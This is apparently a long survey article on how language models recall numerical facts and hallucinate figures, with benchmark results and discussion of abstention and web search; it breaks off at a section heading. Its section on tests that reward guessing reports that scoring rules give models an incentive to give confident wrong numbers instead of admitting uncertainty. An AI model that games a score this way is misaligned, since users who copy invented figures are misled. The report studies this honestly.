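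The effect looks larger in the study's charts because Shah and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong figures by the number of failures, which leaves out correct answers. In the example, this rate rises from 38% to 52%, although the share of wrong figures among all replies barely changes. The same arithmetic is probably part of the reason the charts show high hallucination rates for recent years, when models also give the most correct answers.

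Still, the regression indicates that wrong figures are more common for larger companies, especially with the smaller models. Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies. Another possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that text about a large company also contains many other sums, such as quarterly sales, profits and forecasts, and a model might give one of these instead of the annual revenue.

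### Stock recommendations

In an appendix, the team tested whether poor recall of small companies could affect investment advice. They asked GPT-4o for the revenues of 2,751 companies from 2018 to 2022, then for a forecast for 2023 and a recommendation for 2024. The model had to answer "buy", "sell" or that it did not know enough about the company.

A tenfold increase in market value raised the share of "buy" recommendations by about 7.5 percentage points and lowered the share of "do not know" replies by about 6.5 points. (The paper doesn't state that these coefficients are in percentage points, but they add up to zero across the three answers, as changes in probability must.) Taken at face value, the regression predicts that GPT-4o would answer "do not know" for about 89% of companies worth $1 billion, "buy" for about 10% and "sell" for about 1%.

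A preference for large companies could steer money away from small ones if many investors followed such advice. The regression includes only company size, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o declined because it couldn't recall the revenues. The model may also have learned favourable opinions about well-known companies from its training text. The test covers one model and one year, and Shah and colleagues call it a "tiny experiment".

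### July temperatures around the world

How well a model recalls a company's revenue depends on how much people write about the business. Temperatures are a different kind of test, because a model could estimate them from general knowledge of geography. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked for the average July temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. The prompt gave the coordinates and, where available, the country, region and nearest city. The team asked each question ten times and compared the average answer with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

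GPT-5 had the lowest root mean square error (RMSE), at 3.49 °C, and most of the 17 models and settings had errors between 3 and 6 °C. GPT-5's answers reproduced the general pattern of hot deserts, warm tropics and cool northern lands. ClimateGPT 70B, which its developers had trained further on texts about climate, had the highest error, at 10.20 °C. Such texts may discuss climate policy and science at length without giving local temperatures.

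The overall figure hides a large difference between lowlands and mountains:

| Altitude | Share of points | GPT-5's RMSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.93 °C | −0.14 °C |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.30 °C | +0.61 °C |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.11 °C | +1.50 °C |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.23 °C | +3.76 °C |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.49 °C | +7.27 °C |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.66 °C | +10.64 °C |
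| 3,000–3,500 m | 0.6% | 12.44 °C | +10.92 °C |
| 3,500–4,000 m | 0.5% | 11.24 °C | +8.58 °C |
| Above 4,000 m | 1.5% | 11.29 °C | +9.47 °C |

Points above 1,500 metres make up a tenth of the total but account for about two thirds of GPT-5's squared error. Most of that error comes from answers that are far too warm.

The prompt did not state the altitude, so a model had to infer it from the place. The nearest city can be a poor guide to altitude. Greenland's towns, for example, are on the coast, while much of the island is a high ice sheet. GPT-5's answers for Greenland were notably too warm, as they would be if it gave the temperature of the nearest town, though the study doesn't establish that this happened.

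For someone asking about an ordinary town, the lowland error of about 2 °C is probably a better guide than the overall 3.49 °C. The overall figure also gives too much weight to the far north, because the team counted every grid point equally even though a point at 60 degrees north represents half as much land as one at the equator. However, the study didn't compare the models with a simple rule based on latitude and altitude, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy required recalling anything about the particular place.

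#### The effect of place names

In a second test, the team withheld the names of the country, region and city and gave only coordinates. The error rose by an average of 27% across the 13 model settings they tested both ways. For GPT-5-mini it rose from 3.68 to 5.57 °C, and for Google's Gemma 27B from 4.49 to 7.05 °C. They did not run this test on GPT-5 itself.

The coordinates already identify the point, so in principle the names add no geographical information. They help because people writing about the weather usually name a place, such as Lagos or Bremen, and hardly ever give coordinates. Removing the names made almost no difference for several of the weaker models, which were apparently estimating from latitude or broad region even when given the names.

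### An accurate average with the wrong local changes

Kuznetsov and colleagues also asked how much July temperatures had changed at each point between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C of warming across all points, close to the 1.05 °C in the ERA5 record. But from point to point, its answers had almost no correlation with the recorded changes, so they gave little indication of which places had warmed more than average.

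An example with three invented places shows how both results can be true:

| Place | Recorded warming | Model's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 °C | 1.2 °C | +0.7 °C |
| B | 1.0 °C | 0.6 °C | −0.4 °C |
| C | 1.5 °C | 1.2 °C | −0.3 °C |
| Average | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C | 0.0 °C |

The model is wrong about every place, but its errors cancel out, so the average is exactly right. The correlation between the two columns is zero. The model gives the same figure for places A and C, although C warmed three times as much as A.

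In this example, the model would have done better by answering with the average, 1.0 °C, everywhere. Its mean absolute error would have been 0.33 °C instead of 0.47 °C. In the real test, the smaller model Mistral-small-3.1 came close to doing this, answering about 0.8 °C nearly everywhere. A reader would gain nothing from relying on the regional detail in GPT-5's map, although it makes the map look more informative.

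This is probably because many articles state how much the world has warmed, but few outside the scientific literature give the change in July temperatures for a particular district. Kuznetsov and colleagues add that models don't seem to piece together a local history from scattered mentions of a place at different dates. Similarly, Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled many S&P 500 index levels but gave poor answers about the index's monthly returns.

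The record itself is somewhat uncertain, because a reconstruction of the 1950s is less reliable in regions that had few weather stations. That could lower the correlation, but it probably couldn't bring it close to zero over the whole world. A narrower limit of the test is that the team asked GPT-5 for the change in temperature directly, instead of asking for the two temperatures separately and subtracting them.

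### Differences between countries

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) made the first large comparison of countries. They asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, for about 200 countries. They measured the relative error, the difference between the answer and the true value divided by the larger of the two. If the true value is 20, an answer of 30 has an error of 10/30, or 0.33.

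The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. It rose steadily as national income fell, from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, and the 15 with the highest were all poor. These levels are out of date, since even the best of the 20 models had an average error of 0.19, but the ranking by income was the same for nearly every model.

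Relative error may exaggerate the gap between countries for some statistics. Suppose a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2. The answer is off by only 0.1 tonnes, but the relative error is 0.5. The same miss for a country that emits 14 tonnes per person gives a relative error of less than 0.01. Emissions had some of the widest gaps between countries, and this effect probably contributed to them. It can't explain the gaps in statistics such as unemployment, which isn't consistently tiny in poor countries.

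*Remember This Event That Year?* (Beniwal, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models recall national figures for particular years, using a dataset called TempUN. One question asks for France's GDP per person in 2011 and offers four options. Llama-3-70B chose correctly 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%, when guessing would give 25%. In another 36% of cases, GPT-4 replied that the information was not available.

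The TempUN scores are weak evidence about recall. The published formula should make most wrong options several times larger than the right one, and therefore easy to rule out. GPT-4 scored 2% on yes-or-no questions about whether a figure was higher than in the following year. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, which suggests that GPT-4 often failed to reply in the required format.

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of countries, though it is mainly about events. The researchers collected notable events from Wikipedia's pages on individual years, from 2015 to April 2025, and had a language model write questions from the news articles cited there. The set has 17,370 questions in English about 22 countries and the world as a whole. In April 2025 the team asked nine models these questions, including GPT-4.1.

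Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the countries than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the countries with the lowest accuracy. When the team counted only events before 2023, which all nine models could have seen in training, the gap was still 20 points or more for 9 countries. The figures for single countries are uncertain because this restricted set has about 31 English questions on the Congo and more than a thousand on the United States.

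Accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022, then fell for events near or after the models' cutoffs. The steep decline that Shah and colleagues found spans decades, starting before most companies and newspapers published much online.

#### Official statistics in 2026

The gap between countries has not closed in newer models. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 100 questions about population and health statistics in Nigeria, such as the fertility rate, and on matching questions about the UK and the US. In English, the models scored an average of 20% on Nigeria and 49–50% on the other two countries. The three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the UK and the US, but none of the eight exceeded 31% on Nigeria.

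The comparison may somewhat overstate the difference in recall. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 come from a single 2024 survey whose final report appeared in 2025, so some models may have been trained on little text about it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models scored no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, at 9.2%, but only three questions draw on that census. Some of the British and American answers are probably also easier to guess, because eight or nine questions in each set concern water and sanitation, where the figures for rich countries tend to be close to 100%.

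A larger test, which did not depend on a single survey, asked Claude Opus 5 a total of 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It answered 96% of the questions on culture correctly and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on statistics. The reference answers for the statistical questions came from the World Bank and a long-running programme of health surveys. Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers, though it was instructed to accept rounded figures and reject materially different ones.

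### Fame, text, language and data quality

Smith and colleagues found that models recall more about subjects with more published work, which fits most of the gaps above. "More published work" can mean several things, though, and the studies let us separate some of them.

Models can recall a country's best-known facts but not its figures. Claude Opus 5 could name leaders and landmarks across Africa and still miss three quarters of the statistics. Population is also a poor predictor of accuracy. In TiEBe, the rank correlation between a country's population and the models' accuracy on English questions was 0.15, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.73 for the size of its economy. Economic size is probably a better indicator of how much text exists about a country, because rich countries have more news organisations and put more of their records online.

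Afolabi and colleagues go further and argue that online prominence can't cause the Nigerian gap, because the US is far more prominent than the UK and the models scored almost the same on both. That conclusion is too strong, because both countries have statistical agencies whose figures get wide coverage in English. Comparing them reveals little about a country whose figures get hardly any.

Models can recall local figures poorly even in a country they otherwise know well, such as the US, which is rich and English-speaking and has good statistics. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models and settings on questions about US counties, including figures such as median household income. Without search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within 2% of the official figure on only 12.8% of the numerical questions. On questions about local events and culture, it was right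 52.5% of the time. The 2% margin is strict, and some of the figures are obscure, such as the share of cropland that farmers fertilise.

#### Language

Language matters less than the country for models that are good at many languages. These are the average scores of the eight models in the Nigerian study, in per cent:

| Language of the question | UK and US combined | Nigeria | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
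| English | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 45 | 18 | 27 |
| Hausa | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Igbo | 34 | 13 | 21 |
| Yoruba | 27 | 11 | 16 |

Asking in Yoruba instead of English lowers accuracy by more than 20 points on questions about the UK and the US, but by only 9 on questions about Nigeria, where accuracy in English was already lower. The weaker models account for most of this drop. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their accuracy on British and American facts when they answered in Nigerian languages.

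In TiEBe, translating the questions into each country's own language changed average accuracy by less than 3% in 10 of 16 countries. The large losses were in Amharic, for Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, for Papua New Guinea. Much of the accuracy gap remains even when questions about Ethiopia are asked in English.

#### Tables and conflicting figures

The form in which statistics appear may explain why recall differs so much between African politics and African statistics. Afolabi and colleagues point out that every figure in their test is public but sits in a table inside a PDF report, while models train mostly on running prose. This explanation is plausible because text extraction often damages or deletes tables, and it would also explain the poor results for US counties. Nobody has tested it directly, which would require training two models that differ only in whether they saw the tables.

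Poor data could also lower the scores. Statistics for low-income countries often rest on occasional surveys, and different organisations publish different values. The World Bank and national health surveys disagree on fertility rates, for example, so Afolabi and colleagues had to choose one source for each statistic. A model that had learned another source's value could be marked wrong. None of these studies measured how often that happened.

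One result from WorldBench suggests that a lack of usable data is not the main problem. When Moayeri and colleagues gave a Cohere model retrieval from the web, the gap in its average error between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The web therefore held figures close to the official ones for poor countries as well as rich ones, and the model could use them once it retrieved them, but it had not retained them from training.

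## Can a model tell when it does not know a figure?

A model that has not retained a figure often gives a number anyway, which does more harm than saying it does not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

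Kalai and two of his three co-authors work at OpenAI. The four argue that training on text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### Facts that appear once

A base model, which developers have not yet trained to answer questions, only continues text. A sentence that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so a base model assigns most of its probability to dates, whether or not it has retained the right one.

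Kalai and colleagues work out how often the date will be wrong by comparing writing statements with an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting task, half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model accepts any statement to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that a base model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus some correction terms.

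Sorting works when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday, so a model can't sort birthdays that its training text never mentioned. The share of such missing facts can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher's notebook is full of species seen only once, there are probably many more species still to see. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates how much is missing altogether. This gives a floor for the error rate:

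error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose 20% of birthday examples concern a birthday that appears only once. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so 2/m is about 0.005. With a billion examples, the third term is also about 0.005, and a calibrated base model would get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, and the formula gives no minimum error rate.

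Ordinary training tends to correct a model's probabilities if they are generally too high or too low, because rescaling them reduces its training penalty. Later training can undo this. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on ratings of its answers. So even if a base model's probabilities are a good guide to its errors, the confidence a finished chatbot expresses may not be.

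### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that most tests developers use to compare finished models reward guessing, however unsure the model is. These tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right about an inflation rate, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

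"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence target in each question. For example, a question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, because a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. For a target t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t). With a 90% target, a model that is 95% sure would gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering. One that is 80% sure would lose one point on average, so it should abstain.

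### How well the argument fits figures

The floor on hallucinations applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed set of questions and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem explains where false figures come from, but it doesn't show that chatbots have to produce them.

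Birthdays also fit the theorem better than economic statistics do. The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, but unemployment in one month is close to unemployment in the next, so a model can often estimate a month it has not retained. The floor is also lower when there are few plausible wrong answers. If there are only ten, the term 2/m lowers it by 20 percentage points. A small company's closing share price on an ordinary day in 2004 is more like a birthday, because few pages state it and it is hard to work out to the cent.

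In another respect, the floor is probably too low, because it counts only facts that appear once. In the experiments with invented biographies described earlier, models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer.

Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the theorem, which left out questions and abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version's basic bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of statements missing from it. Kalai and Vempala avoided this only by adding an assumption about how probability is spread over the missing statements.

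The argument that grading gives models an incentive to guess seems harder to dispute, but its evidence is a survey of scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues did not train two models under different rules and compare how often they guessed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Claims of knowledge and right answers

FinDendro, a test by Qian and colleagues, directly measures whether a model can tell which figures it knows. It contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic and market figures such as inflation, interest rates and exchange rates, 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 are monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The right answer is always the value as first published.

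Each question about a number offers four values, spaced roughly one typical monthly change apart. Qian and colleagues scored knowledge only on the 1,007 numerical facts that the persistence baseline gets wrong, plus all the Federal Reserve outcomes. The rate stayed the same in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over rises, cuts and unchanged months. Always answering "unchanged" would therefore score only a third. Random guessing would score about 27% overall.

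In a separate prompt, the model had to choose a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". The table shows, in per cent, how often each model was right and how often it chose "I know this value". The last two columns give its accuracy in the first prompt, separately for the facts it marked as known and as unknown in the second.

| Model | Right | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it disclaimed |
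|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 95 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 65 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 83 | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43 | 48 | 58 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 69 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 71 | 38 | 31 |

GPT-5 was reliable when it said it knew a fact, but not when it said it didn't. The two small Qwen models, by contrast, claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but scored not far above chance, and they were only slightly more accurate on the facts they claimed to know. For Qwen3-8B, this difference could be due to chance when only facts from the same period are compared.

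The gap between GPT-5's 76% and 38% is somewhat exaggerated, because the first figure covers the 1,340 scored facts and the second covers all 2,226. The team's breakdown by period implies that GPT-5 claimed to know roughly 45% of the scored facts, which still leaves a gap of about 31 percentage points.

The 61% also combines two different periods. Up to the third quarter of 2024, where GPT-5's measured knowledge ends, it got 75% of the facts it disclaimed right. After that, it disclaimed almost everything and was right 33% of the time, not much better than guessing. So GPT-5 recognised where its knowledge stopped, but was much worse at telling which earlier figures it had retained.

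To separate these two abilities, Qian and colleagues compared accuracy on claimed and disclaimed facts within the same period. The difference was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama-3.3-70B, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. By this measure, GPT-4o was best at distinguishing facts it could recall from those it could not, although GPT-5 recalled far more facts correctly.

Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know facts from as late as the first quarter of 2023, but its measured knowledge, judged by correct answers, ended seven quarters earlier. When asked directly for its cutoff, it gave the stated date of December 2023. Perhaps it had learned that date, or absorbed enough text from those years to recognise the period, without retaining the figures. A looser definition of where knowledge and claims end still gives a gap of six to seven quarters. For GPT-4o, the same change increases the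 gap from one quarter to six, so its estimate is much less certain.

#### Share prices, statistics and interest-rate decisions

The models denied knowing share prices far more often than other facts. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of prices. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on 49% and claimed to know 2%, and GPT-4o was right on 33% and claimed to know almost none.

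Most of the models also claimed to know fewer economic statistics than they got right. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, claiming to know 53% and getting 32% right. For Federal Reserve decisions, the models' claims were much closer to their accuracy, ranging from 16 percentage points too high to 4 points too low.

The models may have claimed to know so few share prices because a price has to be right to the cent, while an interest rate decision can only be to raise, lower or hold. This difference also raises the question of whether choosing the right price from a list should count as knowing it.

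### Choosing a figure and producing one

FinDendro supplies four candidate values, which makes the task easier than when someone asks a chatbot for Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 without giving any options.

The simpler explanation is lucky guessing. If a model remembered a share k of the facts and guessed the rest with a 27% chance of being right, it would score k + 0.27 × (1 − k). GPT-5's score of 76% would then mean it remembered about 67% of the facts, and Qwen3-8B's 36% would mean it remembered about 12%.

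Multiple-choice questions also give full credit for rough knowledge. GPT-5 chose the correct price for Intel, $55.51, while stating that it did not know the price. Suppose the other options were $51.51, $59.51 and $63.51 (invented here for illustration). A model that remembered only that Intel traded at about $57 would choose $55.51 because it is the closest. Without the options, the same model might answer $57 and give the user a wrong price.

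This makes it less clear that GPT-5 understated its knowledge. Qian and colleagues treat a disclaimer followed by a right choice as knowledge that the model failed to report. But if GPT-5 could recognise $55.51 but not produce it, "I do not know this value" was a fair reply. This is plausible, because Calderon and colleagues found that models store more facts than they can recall. Testing this would require asking for the same prices without options, which FinDendro does not do.

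A user should therefore expect fewer exact answers than the 76% suggests. But a strong model that says "I don't know" may still have retained something, so it may be worth asking for a best guess if a rough figure is enough. If the exact figure matters, the user needs the source whether or not the model answers.

The models also had to choose between two fixed statements and answered each question once. A chatbot that can write "about 3%, though I'm not certain" might express its uncertainty better or worse.

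### Telling a model that it is an earlier date

A model's claims also depend on how someone frames the question. In another version, Qian and colleagues asked the models to predict each figure, with the options "I already know the outcome" and "I do not know the outcome". They then repeated the question with an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023." The table gives the results before and after they added the date, in per cent:

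| Model | Claimed to know | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 → 1 | 76 → 75 |
| GPT-4o | 33 → 4 | 43 → 44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63 → 0 | 41 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 → 46 | 44 → 43 |

Claims of knowledge almost disappeared from three of the models' answers, while their accuracy hardly changed. When asked to predict Intel's January 2021 price as if the date were the end of December 2020, GPT-5 again chose $55.51 and again stated that it did not know the outcome.

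The models were also told to answer as they would have on that date, when nobody knew the outcome. Choosing "I do not know" arguably followed that instruction, so the result isn't good evidence that the models misjudge their own knowledge. It does show that a disclaimer can come from the wording of the question, and that pretending it is an earlier date doesn't remove a retained figure. It is unclear why DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose.

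### Better knowledge or more abstention?

A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests how well models can describe a wide range of subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama gave a false description in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%. Llama made fewer errors only because it declined about 31% of the questions, while Gemma declined less than 3%.

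Abstention has drawbacks, though. In the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. A refusal can also contain false statements. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and checked 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer. Eleven contained false claims about related concepts. A model that declines to give one month's inflation rate might offer a wrong figure for another month.

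The most recent results come from a closed-book benchmark introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its questions cover 41 topics in fields such as business, law and health. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero, so the net score runs from −100 to 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

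Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis listed the two Gemini 3 models in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. The results for the last two models come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November. The percentage of wrong answers is the percentage of right answers minus the net score. For Gemini 4 Carbon, both percentages follow from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%.

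| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Right, among right and wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Google's models improved almost entirely by declining to answer more often. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%, while the share of right answers barely changed. Gemini 4 Carbon went much further in the same direction. Its knowledge has probably improved more than the three-point rise since Gemini 3 Pro suggests, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

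Claude Fable 5.1 seems to recall more facts than the models of early 2026. Its result of 68% is 12 percentage points above the best in March, on a test that has since become harder. But when it can't answer a question correctly, it still usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

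Net scores also depend on the test setup. Anthropic reported 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions, while Artificial Analysis reported 43 for Fable 5.1 in September. Fable's safeguards pass some questions to weaker models, which may explain part of the difference.

Like Shah and colleagues, Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of the total when it calculates the hallucination rate in these rankings. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and wrongly describes it as a share of all answers, which is impossible because the model got 54% right. The rate means that when Gemini 3 Pro did not give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time. A model can also get a low rate while answering few questions correctly. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model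 that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

Which model is better for looking up facts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For someone who will copy a revenue figure into a report without checking it, a wrong answer surely does more harm than that.

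If Kalai and colleagues are right, models should abstain more once prominent tests penalise wrong answers, and this has partly happened. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's main ranking. But Google may have had other reasons for making Gemini more cautious, and Claude Mythos 5.1 moved towards less abstention.

None of these scores are specific to time series. FinDendro suggests that a model's claims are least reliable for exact figures such as share prices, but the strongest models it tested date from 2025, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 Carbon declines to give share prices it has not retained as readily as it declines other questions.

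## Does web search remove the errors?

A chatbot that has not retained a figure can look it up instead of guessing or declining to answer, but this prevents only some failures. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, put the same factual questions to nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised the average share of right answers from 55.5% to 68.8%, removing only about three in ten of the failures.

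### How a chatbot searches

ChatGPT users can switch on web search from a menu, but most probably leave the choice to the model. *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* (2026), a study of ChatGPT by the marketing firm Graphite, describes what happens then. The model first determines whether the question needs fresh information. If it does, the model writes one or more queries, receives a list of results and picks which pages to open, if any, before answering.

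Goodwin (2026) reports in *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* that ChatGPT searches when users ask for sources, when they ask about recent events and when the model lacks confidence. The third trigger is a weak safeguard for older figures, because GPT-5 recognised where its knowledge stopped in Qian and colleagues' test but was much worse at telling which earlier figures it had retained. If current models are similar, a chatbot will usually search for last month's inflation rate but may answer from recall when asked for a company's 1995 revenue, where recall is far less reliable.

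Even when ChatGPT searches, it rarely reads a whole page. The search consultancy RESONEO captured 1,249 answers in July 2026 for *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) and examined the data that ChatGPT's servers sent with them. For a typical free answer, ChatGPT ran one query, got 11 results and opened none of the pages. It ran six queries and got 100 results for a typical answer from a paid account in the slower "thinking" mode, but it didn't open a page for most of those answers either.

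If the model doesn't open a page, it receives the page's address, title and usually a snippet of its text. OpenAI's own index, which supplies most results on free accounts, stores snippets of about 200 characters, taken from the start of the page whatever the user asks.

Short search snippets are a problem for statistics. The text of the BLS release on consumer prices for June 2023 opens with a sentence of about 200 characters that gives the monthly rise, 0.2%. The annual rate, 3.0%, is in the second sentence. A snippet cut from the start of that text would contain a true inflation figure, but not the one most people want. Other search results may well include the 3.0%, since newspapers put it in their headlines.

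OpenAI's index gives news articles more space, with a summary of about 1,100 characters. RESONEO could not find these summaries word for word anywhere on the web and believes a machine wrote them. If so, a figure from a news report can pass through two rounds of machine writing, the summary and the chatbot's answer, before the user sees it.

### How often ChatGPT searches

Most published estimates of how often ChatGPT searches the web come from companies that sell services to businesses hoping to appear in chatbot answers. The longest series is from Semrush, a search marketing software company now owned by Adobe. Between October 2024 and February 2026, its estimates ranged from 15% to 66.3% of sessions. MediaPost notes that OpenAI released and updated many models over that period, any of which may have changed how readily ChatGPT searches.

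Other companies' figures spread even further. Similarweb, which sells data on web traffic, found citations in 6.8% of ChatGPT answers, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). Graphite found signs of search in 58% of answers to questions that compare products or companies. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026), by a company that sells data scraped from ChatGPT, has both the highest and the lowest figures:

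| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semrush | ChatGPT queries with search, US panel, February 2026 | 34.5% |
| Similarweb | ChatGPT answers with citations, all topics, 2026 | 6.8% |
| Graphite | Answers to comparison questions with signs of search, August 2026 | 58% |
| cloro | Answers to commercial questions with search or citations, August 2026 | 86.5% |
| cloro | Answers to informational questions with search or citations, August 2026 | 0.9% |

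The choice of questions explains much of the spread. cloro wrote 50 commercial prompts, such as which project management tool suits a team of twenty, and 50 informational ones, such as what a raccoon is. If 7% of all messages to ChatGPT resembled the commercial prompts and 93% the informational ones, the overall rate would be 0.07 × 86.5% + 0.93 × 0.9%, or 6.9%, almost exactly Similarweb's figure. The real mix is unknown, so this only shows that the numbers can be consistent.

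The search rate also depends on whether it is measured per query or per session. If ChatGPT searched for 30% of queries at random, 30% of sessions with one query would include a search, but 51% of sessions with two queries would (1 − 0.7²). Semrush's panel averaged about 1.2 queries per session for most of 2025 and 1.75 by February 2026. The share of sessions that include a search could therefore rise even if ChatGPT searched no more often per query.

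It isn't clear whether chatbots are searching the web more or less often. Semrush reports that the share of queries using search fell from 46% in late 2024 to 34.5% in February 2026. But the newer study covers only the United States, and the same 46% appears in Semrush's earlier study of worldwide data, described in Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT growing as a traffic referrer, reshaping search behavior*. If Semrush took its starting point from the earlier study, part of the fall may come from comparing worldwide data with US data. Salience (2026), writing about Similarweb's latest report, instead says that AI now searches the live web far more often than it used to.

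None of these estimates is specific to questions about figures. cloro's 0.9% comes from informational questions on topics such as definitions, nature and history, where the answers rarely change, so it doesn't establish that ChatGPT almost never looks up facts. ChatGPT did search when RESONEO asked it questions whose answers change within a day, such as one about a Federal Reserve decision. A question about inflation in June 2023 falls between the two, because the answer is settled but a model can easily confuse it with the figure for another month.

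Whether ChatGPT searches the web also depends partly on chance. Graphite asked it for the best texting service for business 100 times, and it searched in 31% of cases. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different kinds of answer, one recalled and one retrieved. They can't reliably tell them apart by the links, because since May 2026 ChatGPT has sometimes inserted links without showing any sign of a search.

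### Accuracy with and without search

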